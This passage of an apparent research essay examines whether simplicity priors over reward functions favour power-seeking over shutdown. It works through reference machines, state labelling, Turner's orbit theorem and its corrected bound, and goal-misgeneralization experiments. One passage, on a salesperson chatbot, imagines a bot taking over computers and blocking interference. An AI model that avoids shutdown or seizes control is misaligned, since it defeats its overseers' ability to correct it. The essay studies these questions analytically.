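Legg and Veness call this one data point, and take some hope from its being the first and only machine they tried. The result supports the view that a simple machine, chosen without a result in mind, can give sensible rankings that survive small adjustments. But it only weakly supports the claim that simple goals favour power-seeking, because the experiment ranked agents rather than goals and every variant was a version of Brainfuck. Legg and Veness expect a machine like Lisp to favour environments that can be described compactly using lists, and one like Prolog, a language built around logical rules, to favour environments with a logical structure.

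The same method would work for goals. One could draw random programs in several small languages, treat each as a reward function on a small environment, and measure how much of the weight goes to those that favour carrying on.

Those who object that V is contrived are right that the construction gives no reason to think Python, Lisp and binary lambda calculus disagree about power-seeking. The construction also works equally well in both directions, so a sceptic can't use it to argue that simple goals favour shutdown. But it does rule out any proof that relies only on the machine being universal. Anyone who claims that simple goals favour power-seeking therefore has to say which machines the claim covers and argue from some property of those machines beyond universality.

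That property is harder to state than it looks, because a contrived machine and an ordinary one can each simulate the other with a short program. Running U on V takes only k ones. Running V on U takes an interpreter for U, the code for R0 and the number k, and the code for R0 is about one line if R0 is the goal of being off. Similarly, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 can run the ordinary machine using seven extra bits. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes at most the length of a program for the ordinary machine, plus descriptions of π and ε and a fixed overhead.

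The reversal doesn't need a one-bit program for R0 either. In the earlier example with a thousand terminal states, a 20-bit program for being off was enough to cancel odds of 999 to 1. A machine has such a program if it runs U on the rest of the program when the first bit is 0, and returns the goal of being off when the program is a string of twenty ones. Every other goal then grows from 30 bits to 31, and the odds fall to about 0.49 to 1. Programming languages have many built-in words this short, and whether a language has one for being off depends on its designer's interests.

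*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives a related reason to doubt that general results can be proved. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's Legg-Hutter score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The paper suggests that any structural property of the measure will probably either depend on particular choices in the definition or be so general that it is weak. The odds between goals have the same problem, because a few of the shortest goals can outweigh all the rest, and a change of machine most easily rearranges the shortest goals.

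We can accept a measure of intelligence that depends on the machine. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests treating this dependence as a feature, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess environments have short programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. Forecasts are different because they can be wrong. If two machines give opposite odds that an agent will carry on when it could shut down, at most one of them can be a good guide to how often agents of that kind carry on. Choosing a machine therefore means making a factual claim about which goals agents are likely to end up with, and the fact that the machine is universal is no evidence for that claim.

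## Does it matter how the states are labelled?

Even if everyone measured program lengths on the same machine, the length of a goal would still depend on how states are encoded. Encodings can differ in how much they record, which raises its own problems, but they can also record the same information and differ only in the names they give the states.

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent moves among five cells of a grid. We can number the cells from 1 to 5 in order of closeness to the goal cell, number them in any other order, or give each cell a pair of coordinates. The three researchers call all of these ground representations, because distinct states always get distinct labels, and treat two of them as equivalent if their labels match up one to one. That suits their purpose of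 carrying behaviour over from one task to another, but the same goal can have programs of different lengths under equivalent representations.

If the goal cell is number 5 and the numbers rise towards it, the program "return n" gives that cell the highest reward. If the numbers fall towards the goal instead, the same program gives the highest reward to the cell farthest from it, and a program has to return minus n to reward the goal cell most. If the cells are labelled with coordinates, the goal cell is (3, 1), and "return x minus y" rewards it most, because x minus y is 2 there and at most 1 in every other cell.

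### A relabelling works like a change of machine

Take two encodings, e and e', that give every state its own label, and let t be a program that turns a state's e' label into its e label. The converter t then plays the part of the interpreter, so apart from a few bits to join it to the reward program,

```
K_{U,e'}(R) ≤ K_{U,e}(R) + length of t      for every reward function R
```

A converter in the opposite direction gives the other translation constant. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) shows that, for strings, a computable one-to-one relabelling likewise changes description lengths by at most a constant. The proof pads the converter so that the machine can detect where it ends, which lengthens a converter of m bits to 2m + 1 bits.

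We can get the same effect by keeping the labels and changing the machine. Let V be a machine that converts each label it receives using t and then does what U would do. Every goal has exactly the same length on V with e' labels as on U with e labels. V is universal because a program can begin by undoing the conversion. The test for odds therefore also applies to labels, with the lengths of the two converters in place of c1 and c2.

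Relabelling the states can change less than choosing a different machine, though. If both encodings use the same set of labels, switching between them only shuffles the existing program lengths among the goals in each orbit. A goal can therefore get a one-bit program this way only if some rearrangement of its rewards among the states already had one, whereas the machine with a built-in answer could give a one-bit program to any goal.

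### What a converter costs

A grid of 16 rows and 16 columns has 256 states. One encoding numbers the cells from 0 to 255, row by row, and another gives each cell a row and a column. At eight bits a character, the expression `n//16,n%16`, which converts a number to a row and column, takes 80 bits, and `16*r+c`, which converts them back, takes 48 bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) makes the general point that any two computable ways of packing a pair of numbers into one string give complexities that differ by at most a constant.

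Here the two constants add up to 128 bits. That is small compared with most interpreters, but it would still allow the odds to change by a factor of about 3 × 10^38. As with Python and JavaScript, the actual differences are much smaller. For example, a reward of 1 in the top half of the grid and 0 in the bottom half is `n<128` in one encoding and `r<8` in the other, which take 40 and 24 bits.

An arbitrary relabelling needs a far longer converter. There are 256! ways to assign 256 labels to 256 states, and the converter has to specify one of them. The base-2 logarithm of 256! is about 1,684, so a typical scrambling needs a converter of about 1,684 bits. Some scramblings, such as reversing the order, have shorter converters, but fewer than one in a thousand can have a converter more than ten bits shorter than 1,684. The converter back to the original labels is about as long, since it needs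 the same information. Together, the two converters would allow the odds to change by a factor of roughly 10^1,014.

No actual goal changes by that much. After a typical scrambling of the labels, a program that rewards the top half of the grid has to specify which 128 of the 256 labels are in that half. This lengthens the goal's description from 40 bits to about 252 and reduces its weight by a factor of more than 10^63. Some patternless set of 128 cells now has the labels 0 to 127 and gets the 40-bit program `n<128`.

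Under any labelling, a goal that rewards a single state can be written as `n==` followed by a number of one to three digits, so scrambling the labels changes the length of this program by at most 16 bits. The label of the off state would therefore matter fairly little if rewarding only that state always required a program of this form, but shorter programs can pick out some labels.

### Eight states on two machines

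This example and its program lengths are invented. An agent can shut down, which takes it to one terminal state permanently, or carry on and choose among seven others. The eight terminal states are numbered 0 to 7. The agent is patient, so shutting down is strictly optimal when the shutdown state has a higher reward than each of the other seven.

Machines A and B both have short programs for ten reward functions. One returns n, one returns minus n, and the other eight each return 1 if n equals a particular k and 0 otherwise. Both machines use their remaining programs to simulate an ordinary universal machine U, so they are universal too.

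| Reward | Favourite state | Program on A | Program on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 7 | 00 (2 bits) | 100 (3 bits) |
| minus n | 0 | 01 (2 bits) | 0 (1 bit) |
| 1 if n = k, otherwise 0 | k | 10, then k in binary (5 bits) | 11, then k in binary (5 bits) |
| anything else | varies | 11, then a program for U | 101, then a program for U |

Shutdown does not appear in the definition of either machine. If it is state 0, and the last row is left aside for now, "minus n" and "1 if n = 0" are the only two of the ten rewards that make shutdown strictly optimal. On B, "minus n" has a weight of 16/32, "n" has 4/32, and the eight single-state rewards have 1/32 each, for a total of 28/32. The two rewards that make shutdown optimal have a combined weight of 17/32, which is 60.7 per cent of the total. On A, they have 9/32 out of 24/32, which is 37.5 per cent.

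Now suppose that shutdown is state 3. Only "1 if n = 3" favours it, and its weight is 1/32 on both machines.

| Number given to shutdown | Share favouring shutdown on A | Share favouring shutdown on B | Counting the eight states equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 60.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 37.5% | 17.9% | 12.5% |

On B, giving shutdown the number 0 instead of 3 shifts the odds from 27 to 1 in favour of carrying on to 17 to 11 in favour of shutting down, a 42-fold change. The environment and the ten programs stay the same, but the programs express different goals. For example, "minus n" is the goal of reaching whichever fruit or other prize has the number 0 when shutdown is 3, but the goal of being off when shutdown is 0.

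In this example the labels matter more than the machine. No description's length changes by more than one bit between A and B, so the choice of machine can change the odds by at most a factor of 4. That is still enough to reverse the verdict when shutdown is numbered 0.

The claim still fails when the programs in the last row of the first table are counted. On B they have a combined weight of at most 4/32. Even if they all favoured carrying on, shutdown would keep 17/32 of the weight, or 53.1 per cent. With shutdown at 3, its share would reach only 5/32, or 15.6 per cent, even if they all favoured shutting down. The result is less certain on A, where the corresponding programs can have a weight of up to 1/4. With shutdown at 0, its share on A could be anywhere from 28.1 to 53.1 per cent.

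The share of the ten short rewards that favours shutdown averages exactly 12.5 per cent on both machines over all eight numbers that shutdown could have, because each reward favours one state. Equal counting is therefore the right summary for someone who has no idea how the states are numbered, but engineers don't usually number states at random.

### Which labels attract short programs

Programmers commonly write "off" as 0, false or null, and a sensor without power often reads 0. Suppose a robot's state is a list of readings, such as speed, temperature and power consumption, and all of them are 0 when it is off and positive otherwise. "Minus the sum of the readings" is a short program, and it gives the off state the highest score, even if its author wasn't thinking about shutdown.

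However, "the sum of the readings" is at least as short, and it ranks being off lowest. Whether high or low numbers benefit depends on the machine. In Python, at eight bits a character, `s` takes 8 bits and `-s` takes 16, so the program that favours the highest number gets 256 times the weight of the one that favours 0. If an engineer numbered the stages of a process in order, with shutdown last, shutdown would therefore have the better position. States with middle numbers do worse than those at either end because singling them out takes a longer program.

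A special label also shortens the goal of avoiding a state. The Python program `s<1` rewards only state 0, and `s>0` rewards every state except 0. Both take 24 bits. So if shutdown is labelled 0, the goal of being off gets shorter, but so does the goal of being in any other state, which is a power-seeking reward. In JavaScript the shortest versions are `!s` and `!!s`, and the first gets 256 times as much weight as the second. Giving shutdown a default label therefore puts more weight on both the goal of being off and the goal of avoiding it, and which gets more depends on the details of the language.

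Someone who claims that simple goals favour power-seeking therefore has to say how the encoding represents shutdown, or show that the result is the same whichever label shutdown gets. Calling the encoding natural isn't enough, because writing "off" as 0 is also very natural.

### Relabelling in trained agents

Experiments with learning agents show that a re-encoding can change which goal an agent acquires. The clearest case is a maze called Cheese on a Dish, from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). A mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training mazes the cheese sits on a dish, so an agent that heads for the dish does just as well. In a small proportion, which the experimenters vary, the cheese and the dish are in different places. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one.

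The agent sees the maze as a stack of 15-by-15 grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, and D identical grids mark the dish. The agent can see everything relevant with a single dish grid, so extra copies add no information. With D = 1, the cheese and the dish are shown in the same way, each by one grid, and only the reward distinguishes them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps at different values of D, then tested them in mazes with the cheese and the dish apart. With one dish grid, agents usually went for the cheese even when few training mazes had separated the two. Under ordinary training, which draws mazes from a fixed mixture, extra copies of the dish grid made agents much more likely to go for the dish. With six copies, these agents reliably pursued the cheese only when at least about 1 per cent of the training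 mazes separated the two. Training methods that seek out mazes where the agent does badly were much less sensitive to the copies.

Description length would predict a smaller effect. The shortest program that rewards reaching the dish needs only one of the copies, so it gets no shorter when there are six. If we count all programs instead of only the shortest, six equally short programs now reward reaching the dish, so that goal gets about six times the weight, a gain of 2.6 bits. The experiment supports the idea that redundant details of an encoding can influence which goal an agent learns, but it doesn't measure which goals have short programs.

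In a second case, an agent seemed to favour colour over shape. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in a simpler maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each on 1,000 new mazes.

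Most of the agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that this happens because images reach the agent as three separate grids of red, green and blue intensities, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one, and nothing in training favours either. An agent that uses the green grid will go for a green line, which looks like a preference for shape.

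In line with this, agents that more strongly preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, although this relationship explained only 56 per cent of the variation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek didn't try a different colour encoding, so they haven't shown directly that one would change the result. But the agents' choice between "yellow things" and "lines" seems to have depended partly on how the image format splits yellow into colour channels.

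The colour result doesn't carry over to every maze. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours and found that shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did. Black influenced them least of all the features. Part of the reason may be that black is 0 in all three colour grids, and a network multiplies its inputs by weights, so a zero input contributes nothing at the first step. If this guess is right, a label of 0 can be an easy target for a short program but a poor one for a neural network.

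A re-encoding can also affect how well an agent learns a given goal. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) added 256 numbers to the inputs of agents that already received their own coordinates. The numbers were calculated from those coordinates with fixed sine and cosine functions, so the agents gained no new information. The training objective stayed the same, and a short program could undo the change by ignoring the extra numbers, yet the success rate on one large maze rose from 32 to 84 per cent.

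## Does swapping rewards between states rescue the claim?

Swapping the rewards of OFF and CHERRY turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. A program for the new goal can be the program for the old goal plus code for the swap. So if some shutdown goal has a short program under a given machine and encoding, at least one power-seeking goal has a fairly short program too, provided the code for the swap is short.

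In 2021 Alexander Turner, who led the work on the orbit theorem, turned this idea into a theorem about simplicity priors. He wanted to rule out the possibility that power-seeking goals are so complex that any reasonably simple way of choosing a goal would miss them. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that power-seeking goals hold a non-negligible share of the weight. It is still the best published reply to the worry about reference machines, because it applies to every universal machine.

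### The theorem and its proof

Take any situation that meets the conditions of the orbit theorem. Then there is a permutation φ of the states that turns every reward function strictly favouring the other action into a power-seeking one. Turner's theorem gives a number C such that

```
Odds ≥ 2^-C,   where C = K(φ) + a few bits
```

Here K(φ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the permutation. The proof has four steps:

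1. Let R be a reward function that favours shutdown. Define a new reward function that gives each state s the reward R(φ(s)). By the choice of φ, the new function is power-seeking.
2. To compute the new function, a program can apply φ to the state and pass the result to the shortest program for R. The new function's description is therefore at most C bits longer than R's.
3. The new function therefore weighs at least 2^-C times as much as R.
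4. φ never sends two different reward functions to the same one, so adding up over all the shutdown rewards gives the bound.

For example, suppose the states are numbered, with OFF as 0 and CHERRY as 1. In Python, the expression `s^(s<2)` swaps 0 and 1 and leaves every other number alone. It takes seven characters, or 56 bits. If we ignore the code that passes the result on, the power-seeking rewards have at least 2^-56 (about 1.4 × 10^-17) times the weight of the shutdown rewards.

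The bound looks like the invariance theorem and has the same weakness, because it holds on every machine but the size of C depends on the machine. Turner suggested that he couldn't prove that power-seeking rewards weigh at least as much as the others because certain universal machines might make the others particularly simple to express. The machine V does this for the goal of being off, giving it a one-bit program and putting k ones in front of everything else. With k = 20, the odds on V are at most 1 to 524,288, so C must be at least 19 there. A larger k forces a larger C, and the theorem doesn't limit k.

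### What the constant has to contain

Turner needed C to be small. He argued that a short program could find φ by checking every permutation of the states against the conditions of the orbit theorem. The same program works for every environment, so in the first version of the theorem he treated C as a constant that didn't depend on the environment.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the orbit paper, used the same reasoning when a reader asked Turner whether a more realistic prior would overturn his results. Shah replied that for every reward function that doesn't favour the power-seeking action, there are N that do, each longer by at most a small constant.

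The first objection from a commenter called Ofer was that a program has to specify which of the N permutations it uses. If that takes n bits, each new goal's weight falls by a factor of 2^n, so the N new goals together outweigh the old one only if n is less than log2 N, which he doubted was possible. Shah accepted this and added a term for the logarithm of N. He now claimed only that power-seeking was at worst a little less probable than the alternative, and he expected this bound to be loose.

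Ofer's second objection was that the constant need not be small. The search program checks each permutation against the environment, so it needs the environment's states, actions and transition probabilities. A reward program receives only a state as input, so it has to contain a description of the whole environment, and the "constant" can grow without limit. Ofer thought that even for a very simple environment, the description and the checking code would take far more than 100 bits.

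Shah retracted the claim, marking his earlier paragraph as wrong but leaving it up for the record. He added that similar results probably still hold in practice, but that the case was weaker than he had thought. Turner at first replied that the argument was useful even if the permutation took some more bits. In a later correction, he explained that the proof had treated the environment as an input without counting the bits needed to describe it. If that were allowed, any string would have a trivially short description, because a program that copies its input can print any string it is given. Turner concluded that the lower bound gets weaker as environments get more complex.

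With C = 100, the theorem guarantees that power-seeking rewards weigh at least 2^-100 (about 8 × 10^-31) times as much as shutdown rewards. The proof therefore doesn't rule out odds of 10^30 to 1 in favour of shutdown, though the true odds may be far better for power-seeking, as Ofer himself noted.

The correction doesn't always make C large, because a program that already contains the right swap doesn't have to search for φ. For a patient agent, swapping OFF with any one other terminal state is enough. In an environment with 256 terminal states, specifying which two to swap takes about 15 bits plus some fixed code, and the rest of the environment doesn't affect this length. Ofer's objection is much more serious when φ has to move many states.

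### What a permutation costs under different labels

A permutation has to move many states when the agent discounts later rewards, because the rewards it collects along the way also matter. Suppose a wall divides a 16-by-16 grid into mirror-image halves, except that the right half has one extra exit. The agent has to choose a half and can't go back. Going right keeps more options open. For the orbit theorem to apply at every discount rate, the permutation φ has to swap every cell on the left with its mirror image on the right.

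If each cell has a row r and a column c from 0 to 15, the rule for swapping it with its left-right mirror image is `15-c`, which takes 32 bits. If the cells are instead numbered row by row from 0 to 255, the rule `n^15` makes the same swap and also takes 32 bits.

If the 256 labels are now scrambled, and the walls inside each half allow only one suitable pairing of the cells, the program has to specify which label goes with which. There are 255 × 253 × 251 × ... × 1 ways to pair 256 labels, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 840. As with scrambled labels in general, very few pairings have a description much shorter than 840 bits.

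| How φ is described | Bits for φ | Odds that the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror rule, cells labelled by row and column | 32 | at least 2 × 10^-10 |
| Ofer's figure for a very simple environment | over 100 | at least some figure below 10^-30 |
| Mirror pairing, scrambled labels | about 840 | at least 10^-253 |

The environment and the agent's options are the same in the first and last rows. Scrambling the labels may change the odds by much less than this, since it changes the lengths of goals on both sides, but it makes the guarantee worthless. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore has to assume both an encoding in which the environment's symmetry is easy to state and a machine on which the code for it is short.

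Swapping rewards would take more code for a real shutdown. If states are encoded as camera images, even swapping "off" with one other outcome requires code to recognise from the pixels that the machine is off and to turn the image into a picture of the other outcome.

### Do many permutations make up for it?

Turner expected the bound to be very loose, for several reasons. The proof counts only the power-seeking rewards that come from permuting shutdown rewards, and there are many others. It also uses a single permutation when many would work. For any reward function, at least half of all permutations of the states produce a reward function that at least weakly favours seeking power, and it seemed implausible to him that all of these are complex. He added that most individual shutdown rewards of interest have a weight of less than one in a trillion. This last reason is weak, because the two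 totals depend mainly on the few shortest goals on each side.

The appeal to many permutations is more promising. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million suitable permutations would guarantee a stronger incentive than one. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that they do when reward functions are counted. When reward functions are weighted by simplicity, the answer depends on how much the permutations lengthen the functions' descriptions.

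Suppose that several permutations work and that the i-th costs c_i bits. In the best case, no two of them ever produce the same power-seeking reward function. Each one then contributes its own copy of the shutdown weight, reduced by a factor of 2^c_i, so

```
Odds ≥ 2^-c_1 + 2^-c_2 + 2^-c_3 + ...
```

With a thousand terminal states, there are 999 ways to swap OFF with another one. Naming the other state takes about ten bits, so the 999 swapped copies together have about 999/1,024 of the weight that one copy would have if it didn't have to name a state. The number of swaps therefore roughly offsets the bits needed to name the state, but not the bits needed for the code that does the swap, which every copy includes.

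By Kraft's inequality, the sum on the right can't exceed 1 if the program for each permutation is self-delimiting, so this method can never prove odds above 1, however many symmetries the environment has. Using every possible permutation doesn't help, because a typical one takes about as many bits to specify as it takes to pick it out from all the others. Ofer's first objection was a special case of this general limit.

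The odds can rise above 1 only if some power-seeking goals have short programs that don't come from permuting a shutdown goal. That was Turner's first reason for thinking the bound loose, and it is a good one. In many languages, the goals of reaching a particular prize or of maximising some quantity have short programs. But relying on such goals brings back the question of which goals have short programs in which language, which the theorem was supposed to avoid. Turner thought that power-seeking rewards "may well end up with a significant chunk" of the probability, but he didn't prove it.

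He also noted that if the bound were nearly tight, the permuted prior would favour power-seeking with extremely high probability. For example, if C is 100 and the odds are about 10^-30, swapping the labels of OFF and the other state would give odds of at least 10^30. Turner found this troubling because a permutation can be seen as a way for designers to specify a goal wrongly. It is at least as troubling for anyone who hopes that the odds don't depend on the labels.

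A commenter suggested an argument that could work with a much larger C. The worry about advanced agents is mainly that their goals won't match human interests, so one could compare simple power-seeking goals with human-aligned goals and ignore the simple shutdown goals. If the simplest goal overall is 20 bits shorter than the simplest aligned one, and a permutation adds at most 15 bits, then the simplest power-seeking goal is at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest aligned one. The commenter made up these numbers, but a description of what humans value could easily take thousands of bits, so the argument could hold even if C is large.

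Turner liked the idea but pointed out a gap. The simplest reward function probably gives every state the same reward, which leaves the agent indifferent, and permuting it changes nothing. So the argument has to start from the simplest goal that favours one action. Even then it wouldn't compare carrying on with shutting down, because an agent with aligned goals could also have good reason to keep running. It would support a different claim, that simple goals are rarely aligned, which would need its own argument about reference machines.

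### Turning a goal upside down

Multiplying every reward by minus one is a simpler way to turn a shutdown goal into a power-seeking one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* uses the same method to show that, in a "reasonable" language, any account of a person's behaviour as the pursuit of some reward has an alternative of comparable complexity with the opposite reward. The alternative also reverses the planner, so the behaviour stays the same.

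If a reward function strictly favours shutting down, shutting down earns more than anything the agent could do by carrying on. Changing the sign of the rewards makes shutting down earn less than any of these alternatives, so carrying on becomes strictly optimal. Different reward functions have different negatives, so the rest of Turner's proof still works. The odds that carrying on is optimal rather than shutting down are therefore at least 2^-c, where c is the number of extra bits needed to change the sign.

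Negating an expression in Python takes three extra characters, a minus sign and a pair of brackets, or 24 bits. Power-seeking rewards therefore have at least one 17-millionth of the weight of shutdown rewards, whatever the environment or the labels on its states. This guarantee is weak, but it avoids Ofer's objection because negation doesn't require a description of the environment.

Changing the sign of the rewards also works in environments where permutations fail. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make it hard to meet the conditions of their theorem about patient agents, and Ofer gave the example of a Pac-Man game with a ghost that moves at random. As a simpler case, suppose that carrying on leads to CHERRY or APPLE with equal probability and the agent cannot choose which. Of the six ways to hand out the rewards 10, 9 and 0, the four that give OFF a 10 or a 9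 now favour shutdown, and only two favour carrying on. Changing the sign still turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on.

The argument requires that shutting down leaves the agent nothing further to choose. Thorstad's Dreamland, the large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, breaks this condition. A goal that gives 10 to one Dreamland state, -10 to another and 0 to everything else favours going to Dreamland, and so does the same goal with the signs reversed.

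Flipping the sign can also change the verdict. In the earlier example with a thousand terminal states, a 20-bit program for the goal of being off reduced the odds to 0.98 to 1. That example left out the goal of being anywhere except off. If that goal also takes 20 bits, it adds as much weight to the power-seeking side as the goal of being off adds to the other side, and the odds become 1.98 to 1. If it takes 28 bits, as it would if negation took one extra character, the odds stay at about 0.98 to 1 and shutdown is still favoured.

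Suppose, then, that a machine gives every reward function and its negative exactly the same length. On this machine, each shutdown reward has a power-seeking counterpart of equal weight, so the odds can't be below 1. Such a machine is easy to build, with the first bit of each program determining whether to change the sign and an ordinary universal machine running the rest.

This seems to be the best support that the published ideas give the claim that simple goals favour power-seeking, and it needs an assumption about the machine that ordinary languages don't satisfy. In Python, for example, `s` takes 8 bits and `-s` takes 16. In the example with eight numbered states, machine B had a one-bit program for "minus n" and a three-bit program for "n", and shutdown won on that machine when shutdown was numbered 0.

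Even with this assumption, the odds in favour of carrying on need not be much above 1. If we add the sign bit to the machine V with k = 20, the goal of being off and the goal of avoiding it have two bits each, and all other goals together have a weight of at most 2^-20. The odds are then between 1 and about 1.000004. Arguments that treat power-seeking as the overwhelmingly likely result of a simple goal need much higher odds.

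### Counts, labels and probabilities

The orbit theorem's count is the same under every encoding and on every machine, because relabelling the states only changes the order in which an orbit's members are listed. But the count need not match the probability, since the members of an orbit can have very different weights.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the extra assumption explicitly. It proves that a randomly generated agent will tend to choose options that offer more power, in several senses of the word. In one of the proofs, inferring the agent's probable choice from the structure of its options requires the distribution over goals to be permutation-invariant, meaning that shuffling the outcomes leaves every probability unchanged. If the outcomes available after one choice are a shuffled copy of those available after another, an agent whose goal is drawn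 from such a distribution is equally likely to make either choice. A simplicity prior generally isn't permutation-invariant. If the goal of being off takes 20 bits to describe and the goal of reaching a certain prize takes 30, swapping the two states changes the weight of each goal by a factor of 1,024.

Averaging a simplicity prior over all the ways of assigning labels to states makes it permutation-invariant. With a thousand terminal states, including OFF, the odds that a patient agent avoids OFF are then at least 999 to 1, whichever reference machine is used. But the averaged prior doesn't describe an agent whose engineers have already written "off" as 0.

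Without averaging, the orbit theorem shows only that at least as many labellings favour carrying on as favour shutdown. In the eight-state example, carrying on wins on machine B for seven of the eight numbers that shutdown could have. Shutdown could still win under the labelling actually in use.

Thorstad says that most other power-seeking theorems build on the same orbital model, and he expects many of his objections to apply to them too. The step from counts to probabilities needs a separate defence in each case.

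### What Turner now thinks of the argument

Turner has since withdrawn his support for much of what he built on the theorem. In 2023 he added a note to the original argument that called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a reward signal mostly adjusts the agent's network during training. It doesn't become a goal that the agent holds, and real agents don't follow optimal policies. He warned that the argument could harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't already absorbed this point.

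In a 2024 note, he says he no longer endorses the piece. He still thinks its technical explanations are correct, but its speculation now seems wrong to him. For example, the piece suggested that symmetry arguments might explain why deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its trainers' goals, is common, but he points out that nobody has shown that it is.

These retractions concern the use of reward functions as a model of what trained agents want. They don't affect the corrected inequality, which still holds with a C that depends on the machine, the labels and usually the environment. In later work, Turner and Tadepalli moved from optimal policies to how training and other decision procedures respond when rewards change. For a claim about simple goals, this shifts the focus from the shortest program for a reward function to what makes a goal easy to produce through training.

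## What if the description of states records more, or less?

Changing the reference machine, or relabelling the states one-to-one, makes programs longer or shorter but doesn't change the set of possible goals. An encoding that records more or less detail does change the set. Suppose an encoding writes both CHERRY and APPLE as FRUIT. A program that reads FRUIT must return the same reward for both, so no program of any length can express the goal "1 for CHERRY and 0 elsewhere". Or suppose the agent can leave a red or a green light showing when it shuts down, and a new encoding records the light but the old one didn't. "Shut down with the green light showing" is then a possible goal, which it wasn't under the old encoding.

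The invariance theorem compares the lengths of two programs for the same reward function. When a reward function exists under only one of the two encodings, there is no other length to compare, so no constant links the two sets of goals. One half of the earlier argument survives if the new encoding e' records everything that e records and something more. Let t be a program that turns an e' string into the matching e string by discarding the extra detail. Every old goal R then has a version that ignores the detail, and apart from a few bits of joining code,

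```
K_{U,e'}(R, ignoring the detail) ≤ K_{U,e}(R) + length of t
```

This bounds the weight that each old goal can lose, but there is no comparable bound for the new goals. Kraft's inequality limits their total weight to at most 1, which still allows them to outweigh all the old goals together.

Equal counting also depends on how finely we describe the states, although relabelling them doesn't affect it. With OFF, CHERRY and APPLE as the final states, an orbit of three distinct rewards favours carrying on by 2 to 1. If we merge the two fruits, the count is even. If we keep the fruits apart and let the agent choose among three lights as it shuts down, the count favours shutdown by 3 to 2. Thorstad's Dreamland reverses the orbit theorem's result in the same way on a larger scale.

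Modellers often have good reasons to add detail to the state. A Markov decision process requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action, and many situations don't fit until the state includes some of the past. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* handles environments with longer memory by converting them into equivalent ones without it. It also lists, among the assumptions of the early theorems, that each state's reward is drawn independently from one distribution. The conversion changes what that assumption means, because the converted environment has more states to draw rewards for.

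### A log of past actions

Ofer, the commenter who found the gap in Turner's proof about simplicity priors, argued that even a trivial addition to the description of states can remove the tendency to avoid shutdown.

Suppose the agent in the small environment has two buttons and presses one of them at each of ten steps. At START, button A shuts it down, which puts it in OFF, and button B takes it to FORK. At FORK, A leads to CHERRY and B to APPLE. In the other three states, neither button does anything. Now suppose the description of the state also includes a log of every press so far. Of the 1,024 possible logs of ten presses, the 512 that begin with A leave the agent in OFF, and the other 512 leave it in CHERRY or APPLE.

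A patient agent cares about where it ends up, and each option in its first decision can now lead to 512 end states. Each log that begins with A has an otherwise identical counterpart that begins with B. Swapping the rewards within every such pair turns each goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on, and vice versa, so every orbit contains equal numbers of both. The odds drop from 2 to 1 to even, although the log influences nothing and the buttons are still useless after shutdown.

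Ofer argued more generally that if an environment always offers the same number of actions, adding a log turns its diagram into an evenly branching tree. The possible futures then look the same from every state, so all states have equal POWER when each state's reward is an independent random draw. He thought it made no sense that a harmless log could stop the instrumental convergence thesis from applying. He suggested weighting each reward function by the probability that we will encounter an AI system that pursues it, and thought this weighting should involve a simplicity prior.

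Turner accepted the calculation and replied that the two conclusions come from two different distributions over goals. If we draw independent rewards for OFF, CHERRY and APPLE and carry them over to the logged environment, every state that ends in OFF gets the same reward whatever its log. The agent then avoids shutdown with probability 2/3, as before. If we draw 1,024 independent rewards for the logged states, the probability is 1/2. Almost all the goals in this larger draw depend on the contents of the log, and Turner was willing to say that such goals show no instrumental convergence. Ofer answered that a simplicity prior has much the same effect as restricting the set of goals, which is what Turner's first distribution does.

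They reached this point while discussing a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Ofer imagined an Earth-like world where each state lists the position of every atom and the bot's chosen text simply appears at each step. A bot whose goal was to maximise the customer's payments might send text that takes over the customer's computer, then many others, and then prevents anyone from interfering. Turner objected that nothing in this world can expand or restrict the bot's ability to produce text. The environment therefore has the same structure as one in which the agent fills a row of slots with strings, where there is no particular string that most goals favour. Finding one reward function that favours a takeover is not evidence that most do.

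Turner's argument is correct for equal counting, but it doesn't carry over to a simplicity prior. Matching the Earth-like world to the row of slots is a one-to-one relabelling, which changes the lengths of programs. A program for "the amount the customer paid" may be fairly short if it reads a world with bank accounts in it, but if it reads a row of strings, it has to compute what each string would have done to the world.

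### Cameras, boxes and reversible physics

Turner thought the log was special because it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed, which no ordinary object does. Ofer gave a more natural example, a robot in a room with a security camera whose recordings are part of the state. Turner replied that once the robot is dead, it makes no more choices for the camera to record, so the usual argument for avoiding death applies.

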